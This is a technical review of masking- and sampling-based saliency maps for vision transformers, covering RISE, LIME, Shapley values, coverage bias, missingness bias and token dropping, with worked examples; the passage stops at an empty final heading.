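# Saliency maps for vision transformers made by masking and sampling image patches

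## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a saliency map claims

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and processing them much as a language model processes words. A saliency map scores each part of an image by how much it mattered to one of the classifier's answers. One way to make such a map is to run the classifier many times on the same image, hiding a different selection of squares each time, and compare the class scores. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) selects squares at random and works with any image classifier. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) is designed for vision transformers and bases its selections on values inside the model. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIS, which also uses values inside the model but removes squares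 in a way that only a transformer allows.

### From pixels to a class score

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the architecture, applying a standard language transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-Base model has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Given a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the model cuts it into non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14.

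Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. A learned matrix maps them to a vector, the patch's token. The token's length doesn't have to match the patch's; it is 768 in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. The model adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector that differs for each place in the grid. It also puts an extra learned vector, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no patch, so the first layer receives 197 tokens, 196 for the patches and one for the class token.

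Every layer has a self-attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of overwriting it; this addition is the residual connection. For self-attention, learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. If $q$, $k$ and $v$ stack these vectors for all tokens, and $D_h$ is their length, the step computes

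$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v .$$

Row $i$ of $A$ contains the attention weights of token $i$. These are positive numbers that sum to 1 and determine how much of each token's value goes into the new state of token $i$. Each of ViT-Base's 12 layers computes attention 12 times in parallel, in heads that use vectors of length 64, so one image produces 144 attention matrices of size 197 by 197.

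After the twelfth layer, a linear classification head uses only the final state of the class token to compute 1,000 numbers, called logits, one for each class in the ImageNet dataset. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A patch can therefore affect the prediction only through information that reaches the class token, either directly or through other patches.

Masking methods exploit two properties of this design. One is that each token carries its own position. Self-attention by itself ignores order, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the result for any of them. Only the position embedding distinguishes a patch of sky at the top of the image from an identical patch at the bottom. Because the model adds this embedding to each token at the start, a token keeps its position information when its neighbours are absent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby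 patches have similar learned embeddings, and that the embeddings reflect the rows and columns of the image, even though the model was not told that the sequence came from a grid.

The other property is that self-attention accepts a sequence of any length. The query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward network all act on one token at a time, and with fewer tokens, $A$ is a smaller matrix. Dosovitskiy and colleagues needed this property for larger images. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 576 patches, and the same layers can process them once the position embeddings are interpolated to the finer grid. Englebert and colleagues use the property to process fewer patches. Their method, TIS, gives the model 98 of the 196 patch tokens, so $A$ shrinks to 99 by 99 with the class token included, and the missing patches don't have to be filled with black or grey. This does not guarantee that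 the model performs well on half an image, which has to be tested separately.

### One map, one class

A saliency map is specific to one model, one image and one class. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a convolutional network, also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the black sheep. In another photograph, of two birds, the same network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" lay on the left-hand bird. The maps show which pixels raised the score for a class, not where cows or people are, so a map can be accurate about the model even when the model misidentifies what is in the image.

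Because a saliency map depends on the chosen class, it can look odd. Englebert and colleagues show a bird with the dataset label "kite", to which the model gave a probability of 0.998 for "bald eagle" and 0.0004 for "kite". The TIS map for "bald eagle" covers the bird, while the map for "kite" covers the background. The softmax is the likely reason. It makes the probabilities sum to 1, so hiding the bird lowers the probability of "bald eagle" and leaves more for the other classes. Englebert and colleagues found that removing the softmax could force the map onto the labelled class, but with a loss of class specificity. They take the original behaviour as proof that TIS is strongly class-specific. It is at least as good a reason not to read much into a map for a class with a probability near zero.

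A patch-based method also produces a map with a fixed resolution. *Learning to Explain* (2023), which trains a second network to predict patch scores, describes the usual last step of interpolating the 196 scores to 224 by 224 pixels. The result looks smooth, but any detail finer than 16 pixels comes from the interpolation.

A method that takes less compute than masking is to apply the classification head to each patch token, as if it were the class token, and colour the grid by the logit for the class. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on dozens of models and counted the images in which the object's patches scored higher on average than the background. ViT-Base did this in 98.4% of images, and DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but a more data-efficient training recipe, in 92.2%. DeiT-Small did so in only 1.4%, so its map was inverted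 almost every time, even though the model classifies well. Training never required the patch tokens to produce a correct map. The head receives only the class token, so the loss does not shape the last layer's patch tokens at all, which is why Schaffer and colleagues decoded the layer before it.

A token can therefore keep its place in the grid without storing legible evidence for the class there. Methods that remove patches and compare outputs measure how the score changes when a patch is removed, so an inverted decoding does not refute their results. The problem can still partly affect ViT-CX and TIS because they use patch tokens to propose masks, but the class score from each masked run determines that mask's weight.

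### Three families of method

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) sorts explainability methods for vision transformers into three families. Attention-based methods use the attention weights, which the model already computes, to trace how information moves from the patches to the class token. Gradient-based methods run a backward pass from the class score to find how strongly it responds to small changes in the pixels or in intermediate values. This takes little compute, but raw gradients are unstable in deep transformers. Perturbation-based methods, such as RISE, ViT-CX and TIS, hide or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, which requires many forward passes.

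Some methods could belong to more than one family. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) counts four families because it separates out the descendants of class activation mapping, which combine activation maps into a weighted sum. Grad-CAM, the best known of these, gets its weights from gradients, so this report groups it with the gradient methods. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proposes a method that sends relevance scores backward through the attention layers and combines them with gradients. The method uses attention weights, but it needs the backward pass to produce a map for a particular class.

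### Why attention weights alone are weak evidence

The attention row of the class token looks like a ready-made saliency map: 196 positive numbers, one per patch, free of charge.

An attention map can misrank patches because it shows the weights $A$ in the formula above, which depend only on queries and keys, while the class token receives $A v$. Suppose the class token gives weight 0.7 to a patch whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.3 to a patch whose value vector has length 5. The contributions have lengths 0.07 and 1.5. The map ranks the first patch far above the second, although the second contributes about twenty times as much. $A v$ then passes through further matrices, the feed-forward network and eleven other layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) adds that attention weights grow more diffuse with depth, as each token becomes a mixture of many others, so a weight on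 token 57 in a late layer is no longer a weight on patch 57.

Attention rollout is a partial repair, due to Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies through the layers:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I .$$

The map is the class token's row of the last $R$. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the attention pictures in their paper, and reported that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. In language models, where Abnar and Zuidema tested it, rollout agreed with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out a word better than raw attention did. But rollout still leaves out the values, and its average weights all heads equally. *There is More to Attention* (2025) observes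 that heads and layers contribute unequally, and filters out the uninformative ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, calls rollout empirically motivated rather than theoretically justified, which seems fair.

The recursion also has no term for the class. The model computes all 144 attention matrices before the classification head produces any logits, so raw attention and rollout give the same map for "cow" as for "sheep". How much this matters depends on the images. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) keeps rollout for a dataset in which every photograph contains one labelled bird, because the map can still show whether the model concentrates on the bird. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges that rollout is not class-specific but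 uses it as a direct reading of how the transformer routes information. Both uses are reasonable, but neither explains why the model gave a particular image its label.

Perturbation methods don't use attention weights, but they differ in how much other access to the model they need. RISE needs only the model's outputs, so it would work on a classifier behind a web interface that accepts images and returns scores. ViT-CX and TIS run no backward pass, but they need activations. ViT-CX makes its masks from the model's patch representations, and TIS collects these representations from every layer. TIS must also be able to drop tokens between the position embeddings and the first layer. Integrated Gradients also doesn't use attention weights, but it needs a model that allows a backward pass because it averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

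### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Nobody has a ground-truth saliency map to compare against. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, which may differ from what a person would point to. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road, so a faithful map should highlight the road. They proposed two scores that test faithfulness experimentally.

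The deletion score tests a saliency map by removing pixels in batches, from most to least salient, and recording the class probability after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. For example, if the probability is 0.9 on the full image and falls to 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as successive quarters of the pixels are removed, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.25. Another map for the same image that yields 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 has an area of about 0.54. A lower score is better, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability drop sharply early on.

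Insertion reverses this process. It starts from a version of the image without usable detail and restores the pixels in order of saliency. Petsiuk and colleagues used a heavily blurred image as the starting point. For insertion, a larger area is better. If the probability climbs through 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is about 0.69; if it climbs through 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the area is about 0.39. In practice the steps are finer. Englebert and colleagues use 224 steps, or 224 pixels per step for an image of this size, and repeat both measurements with four fill values (the mean colour, blur, black and random).

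The pointing game scores a saliency method by the fraction of images in which the map's highest point lies inside the box an annotator drew around the object. Englebert and colleagues left out images whose box covered more than half the area, because such large boxes are hard to miss. This reduced their 5,000 ImageNet images to 2,108. On these, with ViT-Base, TIS scored 0.823, RISE 0.753 and attention rollout 0.127. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout also localized poorly, though its maps were stable. It applied to only one of the seven transformers they tested, because the others have no global attention matrix with a class token from which to read the map.

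## From masked runs to a map: how patch scores are estimated

Let $D$ be the full set of patches in an image, and let $u(S)$ be the class score from running the model with only the patches in a set $S$ visible. With 196 patches there are $2^{196}$ possible sets, about $10^{59}$, so no method can evaluate $u$ on all of them. A masking method instead runs the model on a small sample of sets and combines the results into one score per patch. The fill value for removed patches changes $u$, but not how the patch scores are calculated from it.

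Occlusion, RISE and LIME, three algorithms older than the vision transformer, show the main ways to estimate patch scores from masked runs. They are still the three perturbation-based methods in the 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

### Removing one region at a time

Occlusion hides one region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph, ran a convolutional network at each position, and mapped the resulting probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the class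 probability depended most on the wheel. A strong activation inside the network was therefore a poor guide to which parts of the image the output depended on.

Later versions record the drop in the score,

$$a_j = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{j\}),$$

which is positive when hiding region $j$ hurts the class. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define it on the logit instead of the probability. The two can differ a lot when the model is confident, because a probability near 1 hardly moves even when the logit falls. A negative value means that hiding the region raised the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found such regions in a map for "tiger cat" and suggested that they might contain evidence for competing classes. They also tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and settled on 35 as a good trade-off between sharp and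 smooth maps.

For ViT-Base, removing each patch in turn takes 196 runs plus one on the whole image, while removing each pixel would take 50,176. Occlusion needs few runs for a masking method, but it tests each patch only while all the others are visible. If two patches carry the same evidence, the model's score doesn't fall when either one is hidden, because the other is still there.

### Averaging over random masks

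RISE hides about half the image at once and repeats this thousands of times with different random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected class score given that the mask kept that pixel. The same definition works for patches. If $s_i$ is the class score in run $i$, and $M_i(j)$ is 1 when mask $i$ kept patch $j$ and 0 when it removed it, the estimate from $N$ runs is

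$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \, M_i(j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i(j)} .$$

This is the average class score over the masks that kept the patch.

Suppose an image has four patches, a, b, c and d, and the model is run on all six pairs. The scores are 0.9 for ab, 0.6 for ac, 0.6 for ad, 0.5 for bc, 0.5 for bd and 0.1 for cd. Three of the pairs contain a, so its score is their average, (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70. Similarly, b gets (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.63, and c and d each get (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40. The averages rank the patches even though no run isolated one, because c and d score well only when they are paired with a or b.

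If the model instead needs only one of a and b, the score is 1 when at least one of them is visible and 0 otherwise. Occlusion removes one patch at a time, so the score never falls, and a and b get zero, the same as the useless c and d. Over the six pairs, a and b both average 1, while c and d average (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, because the pair cd scores 0. Sampling ranks the patches correctly because some masks remove a and b together. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes how removing features individually can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal as a group.

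According to Petsiuk and colleagues, masking each pixel independently can have adversarial effects on the classifier, and there are so many possible pixel masks that a good estimate would need far more samples. RISE therefore draws a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell with probability 0.5. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells, and then crops a 224 by 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction. The interpolation avoids hard edges, which the model could treat as shapes. It also produces mask values between 0 and 1, which dim pixels instead of removing them, so the average above becomes a weighted average.

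Petsiuk and colleagues designed these masks for convolutional networks, and the masks don't align well with a vision transformer's patches. A cell is 32 pixels wide, the size of a 2 by 2 block of patches, and the random shift usually leaves its borders inside patches. Neighbouring patches are therefore mostly visible or dim together, so RISE has trouble distinguishing them however many masks it uses.

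On ResNet50, RISE beat occlusion, with a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.142 (lower is better) and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.662 (higher is better). The occlusion baseline moved a 64-pixel window in steps of 8, which gave 441 positions, while RISE used 8,000 masks. Xie and colleagues compared the two on ViT-B/16 and found a similar gap for deletion, 0.234 against 0.291, but almost none for insertion, 0.581 against 0.571.

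### What the average leaves out

Patch c's score of 0.40 is below the mean of 0.53 over all six pairs, so masks that kept c did worse than average. The score could be misread as moderate importance because the plain average has no zero point. A natural alternative is to subtract the mean score over the masks that removed the patch. This gives 0.70 − 0.37 = 0.33 for a, 0.20 for b, and −0.27 for c and d.

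Covert and colleagues point out that game theorists already had a name for this difference, the Banzhaf value, when every subset is equally likely. RISE computes half of it and ignores the masks that removed the patch. For the ranking this costs nothing, provided that every patch has the same probability $p$ of being in a mask. Let $K_j$ be the mean score when the mask kept patch $j$, $R_j$ the mean when it removed it, and $m$ the mean over all masks. Then

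$$m = p K_j + (1-p) R_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad K_j - R_j = \frac{K_j - m}{1-p} .$$

Both $m$ and $p$ are the same for every patch, so the difference is only a shifted and stretched copy of the average.

When patches have unequal probabilities of appearing, the divisor changes from patch to patch, and ranking by average can give a different order from ranking by difference. Suppose $m$ is 0.50. Patch e has $K = 0.60$ and appears in 20% of the masks, and patch g has $K = 0.58$ and appears in 60%. Patch e has the higher average, but g has the larger difference, at 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.20 against 0.10 / 0.8 = 0.125 for e. A patch that appears in most masks pulls the overall mean towards its own average, so a small excess over that mean corresponds to a larger effect. RISE avoids the problem by giving every pixel the same probability, but methods that take their masks from the model's activations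 don't.

The value for c is also negative because every mask keeps exactly two patches. When either a or b suffices, c has no effect, yet its kept-minus-removed difference over the pairs is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, because keeping c leaves only one place for a or b. If each patch were kept or removed by its own coin toss, the difference would be zero. The effect shrinks quickly as the number of patches grows. When a mask keeps 98 of 196 patches, as in TIS, keeping one patch lowers the chance of keeping any other only from 0.500 to 0.497.

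### Fitting a linear model to the runs

LIME replaces the average with a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. On a vision transformer the patches of the grid could take their place. LIME draws a random number of regions to keep, greys out the rest, runs the model, and repeats. It then fits

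$$s_i \approx b_0 + \sum_j b_j M_i(j)$$

by least squares, weighting each run by $\exp(-\delta_i^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\delta_i$ is the distance between the masked image and the original and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. Runs that hide little therefore count for more. Before the final fit, a lasso step (a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero) selects a limited number of regions, ten in the image examples by Ribeiro and colleagues. The coefficients $b_j$ are the saliency scores.

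On the first four-patch example, an equally weighted fit without the constant gives 0.52 for a, 0.42 for b, and 0.07 each for c and d. Adding the two coefficients of a pair reproduces each of the six scores to within 0.04, so the linear description is good. When either a or b suffices alone, the same fit gives 0.67 each for a and b, and 0.17 each for c and d. Because a sum can't represent two patches that are each sufficient alone, the fit predicts 1.33 for the pair ab, which scores 1, and 0.33 for cd, which scores 0.

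Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is strongly non-linear near the image may have no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit on the masked runs and reporting it to the user. This is an advantage over RISE, whose average looks equally presentable whether or not the patches act independently. In Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50, though, LIME with 1,000 samples came between occlusion and RISE on both scores. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute this to the super-pixels, which may not follow the regions that the model uses.

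Occlusion, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are closely related because the same linear regression can produce all three, depending on how it weights the subsets of patches. Covert and colleagues proved that an unregularized linear fit reproduces occlusion if only the full image and the images missing one patch have any weight. Equal weight on every subset gives the Banzhaf value, and a third weighting gives the Shapley value.

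### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the payoff of a joint project among the participants. For patch $j$ among $n$ patches it is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( u(S \cup \{j\}) - u(S) \bigr) .$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $j$, the change in the score when $j$ is added to the patches in $S$. The formula averages this change over all sets of one size, then averages the results over all sizes from 0 to $n-1$ with equal weight. An equivalent procedure is to start from an empty image, add the patches in random order, record how much the score changes when $j$ is added, and average over all orders. If either a or b is enough to raise the score by 1, whichever is added first gets the whole increase. Each comes before the other in half the orders, so each gets 0.5, and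 c and d get 0. The values always sum to the difference between the score on the full image and the score on the empty one.

For the case in which either a or b suffices, the estimators give:

| Estimator | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean when kept, all pairs | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Kept minus removed, all pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Linear fit, all pairs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
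| Banzhaf value, all 16 subsets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, all 16 subsets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree here, but they can differ greatly on a full grid because they weight subset sizes differently. If a mask keeps each of 196 patches with probability 0.5, as for the Banzhaf value, it keeps 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 7. Sets of 10 or 180 patches almost never occur under this sampling, but the Shapley value gives those sizes the same weight as 98.

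This matters most for redundant evidence. If any one of 20 patches is enough for the class, each has a Shapley value of 1/20. With random half-masks, one of these patches makes a difference only when the mask removes the other 19, which happens about once in 524,000 masks. A run of 8,000 masks would almost certainly include no such mask. Random half-masks can therefore handle two redundant patches but fail on twenty, just as occlusion fails on two. RISE's coarse cells help somewhat if the twenty are neighbours, since one cell can hide several of them.

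Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is the most complete of these summaries because it accounts for interactions and divides the whole score among the features. Dividing the whole score matters less for saliency maps, because they are usually rescaled to between 0 and 1, after which the values no longer add up to that score. A better argument for the Shapley value is that it covers a wider range of subset sizes, although this also makes the result depend on how the model responds to almost empty images.

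Nobody can compute the formula exactly for 196 patches. One option is to sample random orders. Another is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented as LIME with a different weighting. A subset that keeps $k$ of $n$ patches has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)} .$$

For 196 patches, the masks that keep exactly one patch have a combined weight about 49 times that of the masks that keep 98. The regression therefore depends most on nearly empty and nearly full images, which RISE doesn't sample. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), found that in practice LIME's exponential weighting distributes non-linear effects quite differently from the Shapley weighting. Fitting all $2^n$ subsets would return the exact Shapley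 values, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the usual fit to a much smaller sample has both bias and variance.

### Sampling error

Every estimate from random masks would come out a little different with another set of masks. If the class scores among the masks that kept patch $j$ have standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the standard error of their average is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{s}_j) \approx \frac{\sigma_j}{\sqrt{pN}} .$$

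The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks. With 4,000 masks, $p = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.3 / √2000 = 0.0067, and halving it takes 16,000 masks. Whether 0.0067 is small depends on the gaps between patch scores. If the object's patches average 0.60 and the background's 0.50, the noise is negligible. But if one patch among many changes the average by only 0.005, its place in the ranking is close to chance.

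Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. Over three independent runs on ResNet50, the deletion score varied by only 0.0005. This suggests that the benchmark score is stable, but individual maps could still be unreliable, because the score is an average over a large dataset and errors on individual images cancel. They attribute the speckled backgrounds in some of their maps partly to sampling too few masks, particularly when objects vary in size.

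LIME has the same problem. Ribeiro and colleagues call it fairly robust to sampling noise because the weighting reduces the influence of distant samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and demonstrates several important sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. An easy check for any of these methods is to compute the map twice with different random seeds and see which patches change rank.

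### Coverage bias

Some methods add up the scores of the masks that kept a patch without dividing by their number. A patch then gains from every mask that contains it, even a mask with a below-average score. Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias, and derived its size when they developed ViT-CX. Let $\mu$ be the mean score over $N$ masks, $\beta_i = s_i - \mu$ the deviation of mask $i$ from it, and $\rho(j)$ the coverage of patch $j$, meaning the fraction of masks that kept it. The uncorrected sum splits in two:

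$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i M_i(j) \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i M_i(j)}_{\text{score differences}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mu N \rho(j)}_{\text{coverage}} .$$

Only the score differences contain information about which patches matter. The coverage term differs between patches only because the masks happened to include some more often than others.

Suppose a method uses three masks. One keeps patches a and b and scores 1.0. The other two both keep c and d, and each scores 0.9. Summing the scores gives 1.0 for a and b and 1.8 for c and d, so the map highlights the wrong half of the image. The mean score $\mu$ is 0.933. The score differences contribute +0.067 to a and b and −0.067 to c and d, which is the right order, but coverage contributes 0.933 and 1.867, which is enough to reverse it. Dividing each sum by the number of masks that kept the patch gives 1.0 for a and b and 0.9 for c and d.

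In the corrected formula the coverage term becomes the constant $\mu N$, which disappears when the map is rescaled:

$$\frac{1}{\rho(j)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i M_i(j) \;=\; \frac{1}{\rho(j)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i M_i(j) \;+\; \mu N .$$

This is $N$ times the average $\bar{s}_j$, so the coverage correction simply restores the formula for the mean when kept.

The bias distorts the map most when nearly every mask scores high, because $\mu$ is then close to 1 and the deviations are small. This is common with vision transformers, which can often recognize an object from any of several small parts. Xie and colleagues found that 20.95% of the images in the ImageNet validation set had a mean mask score above 0.9 on ViT-B/16, with an average variance of 0.036 among the masks' scores. For one such image, of a dogsled, the uncorrected map looked almost the same as a map of coverage.

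Leaving out the correction on DeiT-B worsened the deletion score from 0.211 to 0.303 and the insertion score from 0.802 to 0.727, and it lowered accuracy in the pointing game from 86.9% to 74.4%. This is a large effect for a correction that takes one division per pixel.

Xie and colleagues count RISE among the methods that already make this correction, but Petsiuk and colleagues' formula divides by the expected coverage, not the actual one. The expected coverage is the same for every pixel, so dividing by it can't change a ranking or correct for chance differences in coverage. With 4,000 masks and $p = 0.5$, the number of masks that keep a given patch is 2,000 give or take 32, or 1.6%. At a mean score of 0.9, that variation alone moves the patch's score by about 0.014. If the variance of the scores is 0.036, the sampling error of a true average is about 0.004. For images where most masks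 score high, dividing by the actual count would therefore remove most of RISE's noise without extra model runs.

The correction also has limits. A patch that appears in only one mask receives that mask's full score, and a patch that appears in none gets zero by definition. Dividing by the count also can't separate patches that always appear together. In the example with three masks, a and b receive the same score even if only a affects the model's output, and separating them would require a mask that keeps one without the other.

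## What it means to remove a patch

Every estimator so far needs $u(S)$, the class score with only the patches in $S$ visible, but an image classifier expects a complete image. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, give a precise target for this score. If $f(x)$ is the model's score on a full image $x$, and $x_S$ is the visible part, the target is

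$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, f(x) \mid x_S \,\right],$$

the average score over all images that could contain those visible patches. If $S$ shows only a sheep's legs, the average covers every plausible body and background that could go with them. Nobody can compute it, because no collection of photographs has many that agree exactly on half their patches and differ in the rest. Masking methods approximate it, either by painting over pixels with a fill value or, in a transformer, by leaving tokens out.

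### Fill values as evidence

Every position in a digital image holds a number, and no value marks a position as empty. A convolutional network applies its filters to the whole image and can't skip a region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) list the usual ways to fill a removed patch (black, a random colour, noise, a blurred copy) and see no clear justification for any of them. Black is popular because inputs near zero seem neutral, but a network with bias terms responds to zeros too. Many classifiers also subtract an average colour from each pixel first, so black pixels aren't zero inside the network.

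A vision transformer has the same problem if it receives painted-over pixels. When a patch's input values are all zero, the learned matrix contributes nothing, so the token is just the bias vector plus the position embedding. The token still has a key, so it receives a share of the attention, and a value, which enters other tokens' states.

The fill can also resemble an object. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, the black squares on a grid looked somewhat like a crossword puzzle, and ResNet-50 classified the image as one. With other patterns of black patches, it classified the same photograph as "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

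Englebert and colleagues point out that such an accident affects every class score through the softmax. Suppose a model has only two classes, "sheep", with a logit of 6, and "crossword puzzle", with a logit of 2. The probability of "sheep" is 0.98. If the fill raises the "crossword puzzle" logit to 6 and leaves the "sheep" logit unchanged, the probability of "sheep" drops to 0.50. A masking method would treat this drop as a sign that the hidden patches had supported "sheep", even though hiding them didn't change the "sheep" logit.

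Jain and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias. One way to measure it is to compare how often the model predicts each class on masked images, $P_{\text{masked}}$, and on complete ones, $P_{\text{clean}}$. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)} .$$

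If a model splits its predictions evenly between two classes on clean images but 90% to 10% on masked ones, the divergence is 0.37. The divergence is zero if the proportions stay the same, so it misses errors that cancel out. For example, a model that swapped its two labels on every masked image would score zero if the classes were equally common.

Sridhar and colleagues found a clear case of the bias in a ViT-B/16 they had fine-tuned on brain scans. Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible and the masks avoided the central patches most likely to contain it. This may be partly because such scans normally have a black background.

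Other fill values don't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated their tests on ResNet-50 with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour per pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but doesn't fully remove the content. The researchers could still roughly tell the label of a fully blurred image.

### Dropping tokens

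Jain and colleagues used token dropping before TIS, and the steps are the same in both:

1. Cut the complete image into 196 patches and map each patch to its token.
2. Add the position embedding for each patch's place in the grid.
3. Delete the tokens of the unwanted patches.
4. Keep the class token at the front of the sequence.
5. Run every layer on the shorter sequence and read the class from the final state of the class token.

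The program has to delete tokens after adding the position embeddings. If it deleted them first and numbered the 98 remaining tokens from the start, it would give them the positions of the top seven rows, and the model would receive a scrambled image of half the height.

Let $S^{+}$ be the kept patches together with the class token. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$ in $S^{+}$, the attention weight is

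$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{l \in S^{+}} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{D_h}\right)} .$$

Removed patches appear nowhere in this formula. An alternative is to keep all 197 tokens in the sequence and add a term $c_j$ to each attention score before the softmax, with $c_j = 0$ for kept tokens and $c_j = -\infty$ for removed ones:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D_h} + c_j\right)}{\sum_{l \in D^{+}} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{D_h} + c_l\right)} ,$$

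where $D^{+}$ is the full set of patches plus the class token. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, the removed tokens drop out of the sum, and the weights among the kept tokens are the same as before. The kept tokens therefore leave the first attention step unchanged. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so they also enter the second layer unchanged, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

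This works only if every layer has the mask. A removed token still carries the content of its patch along the residual connection and also collects information from the kept tokens. If the second layer had no mask, all of this would reach the kept tokens. Covert and colleagues mask every layer, using a large negative number in place of minus infinity.

Deleting tokens saves computation, but masking alone does not, because the program still processes all 197 tokens and computes 197-by-197 attention matrices before ignoring part of the result. Masking is still useful for batches, where all sequences must have the same length. When images keep different numbers of patches, Jain and colleagues pad the shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask those.

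It also matters whether the mask is applied before or after the attention softmax. Suppose a token attends to three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first patch before the softmax rescales the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax is not equivalent to dropping the patch's token, because the other weights stay at 0.3 and 0.2 and sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

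Dropping a token also removes the whole patch, whereas RISE can dim a patch to 40%. This rules out methods that find a mask by gradient descent, since these need values between 0 and 1. If a mask follows super-pixels or squares that don't match the grid, Jain and colleagues drop every token that the hidden region touches, which removes slightly more of the image than the mask hides.

### Blacked-out patches against dropped tokens

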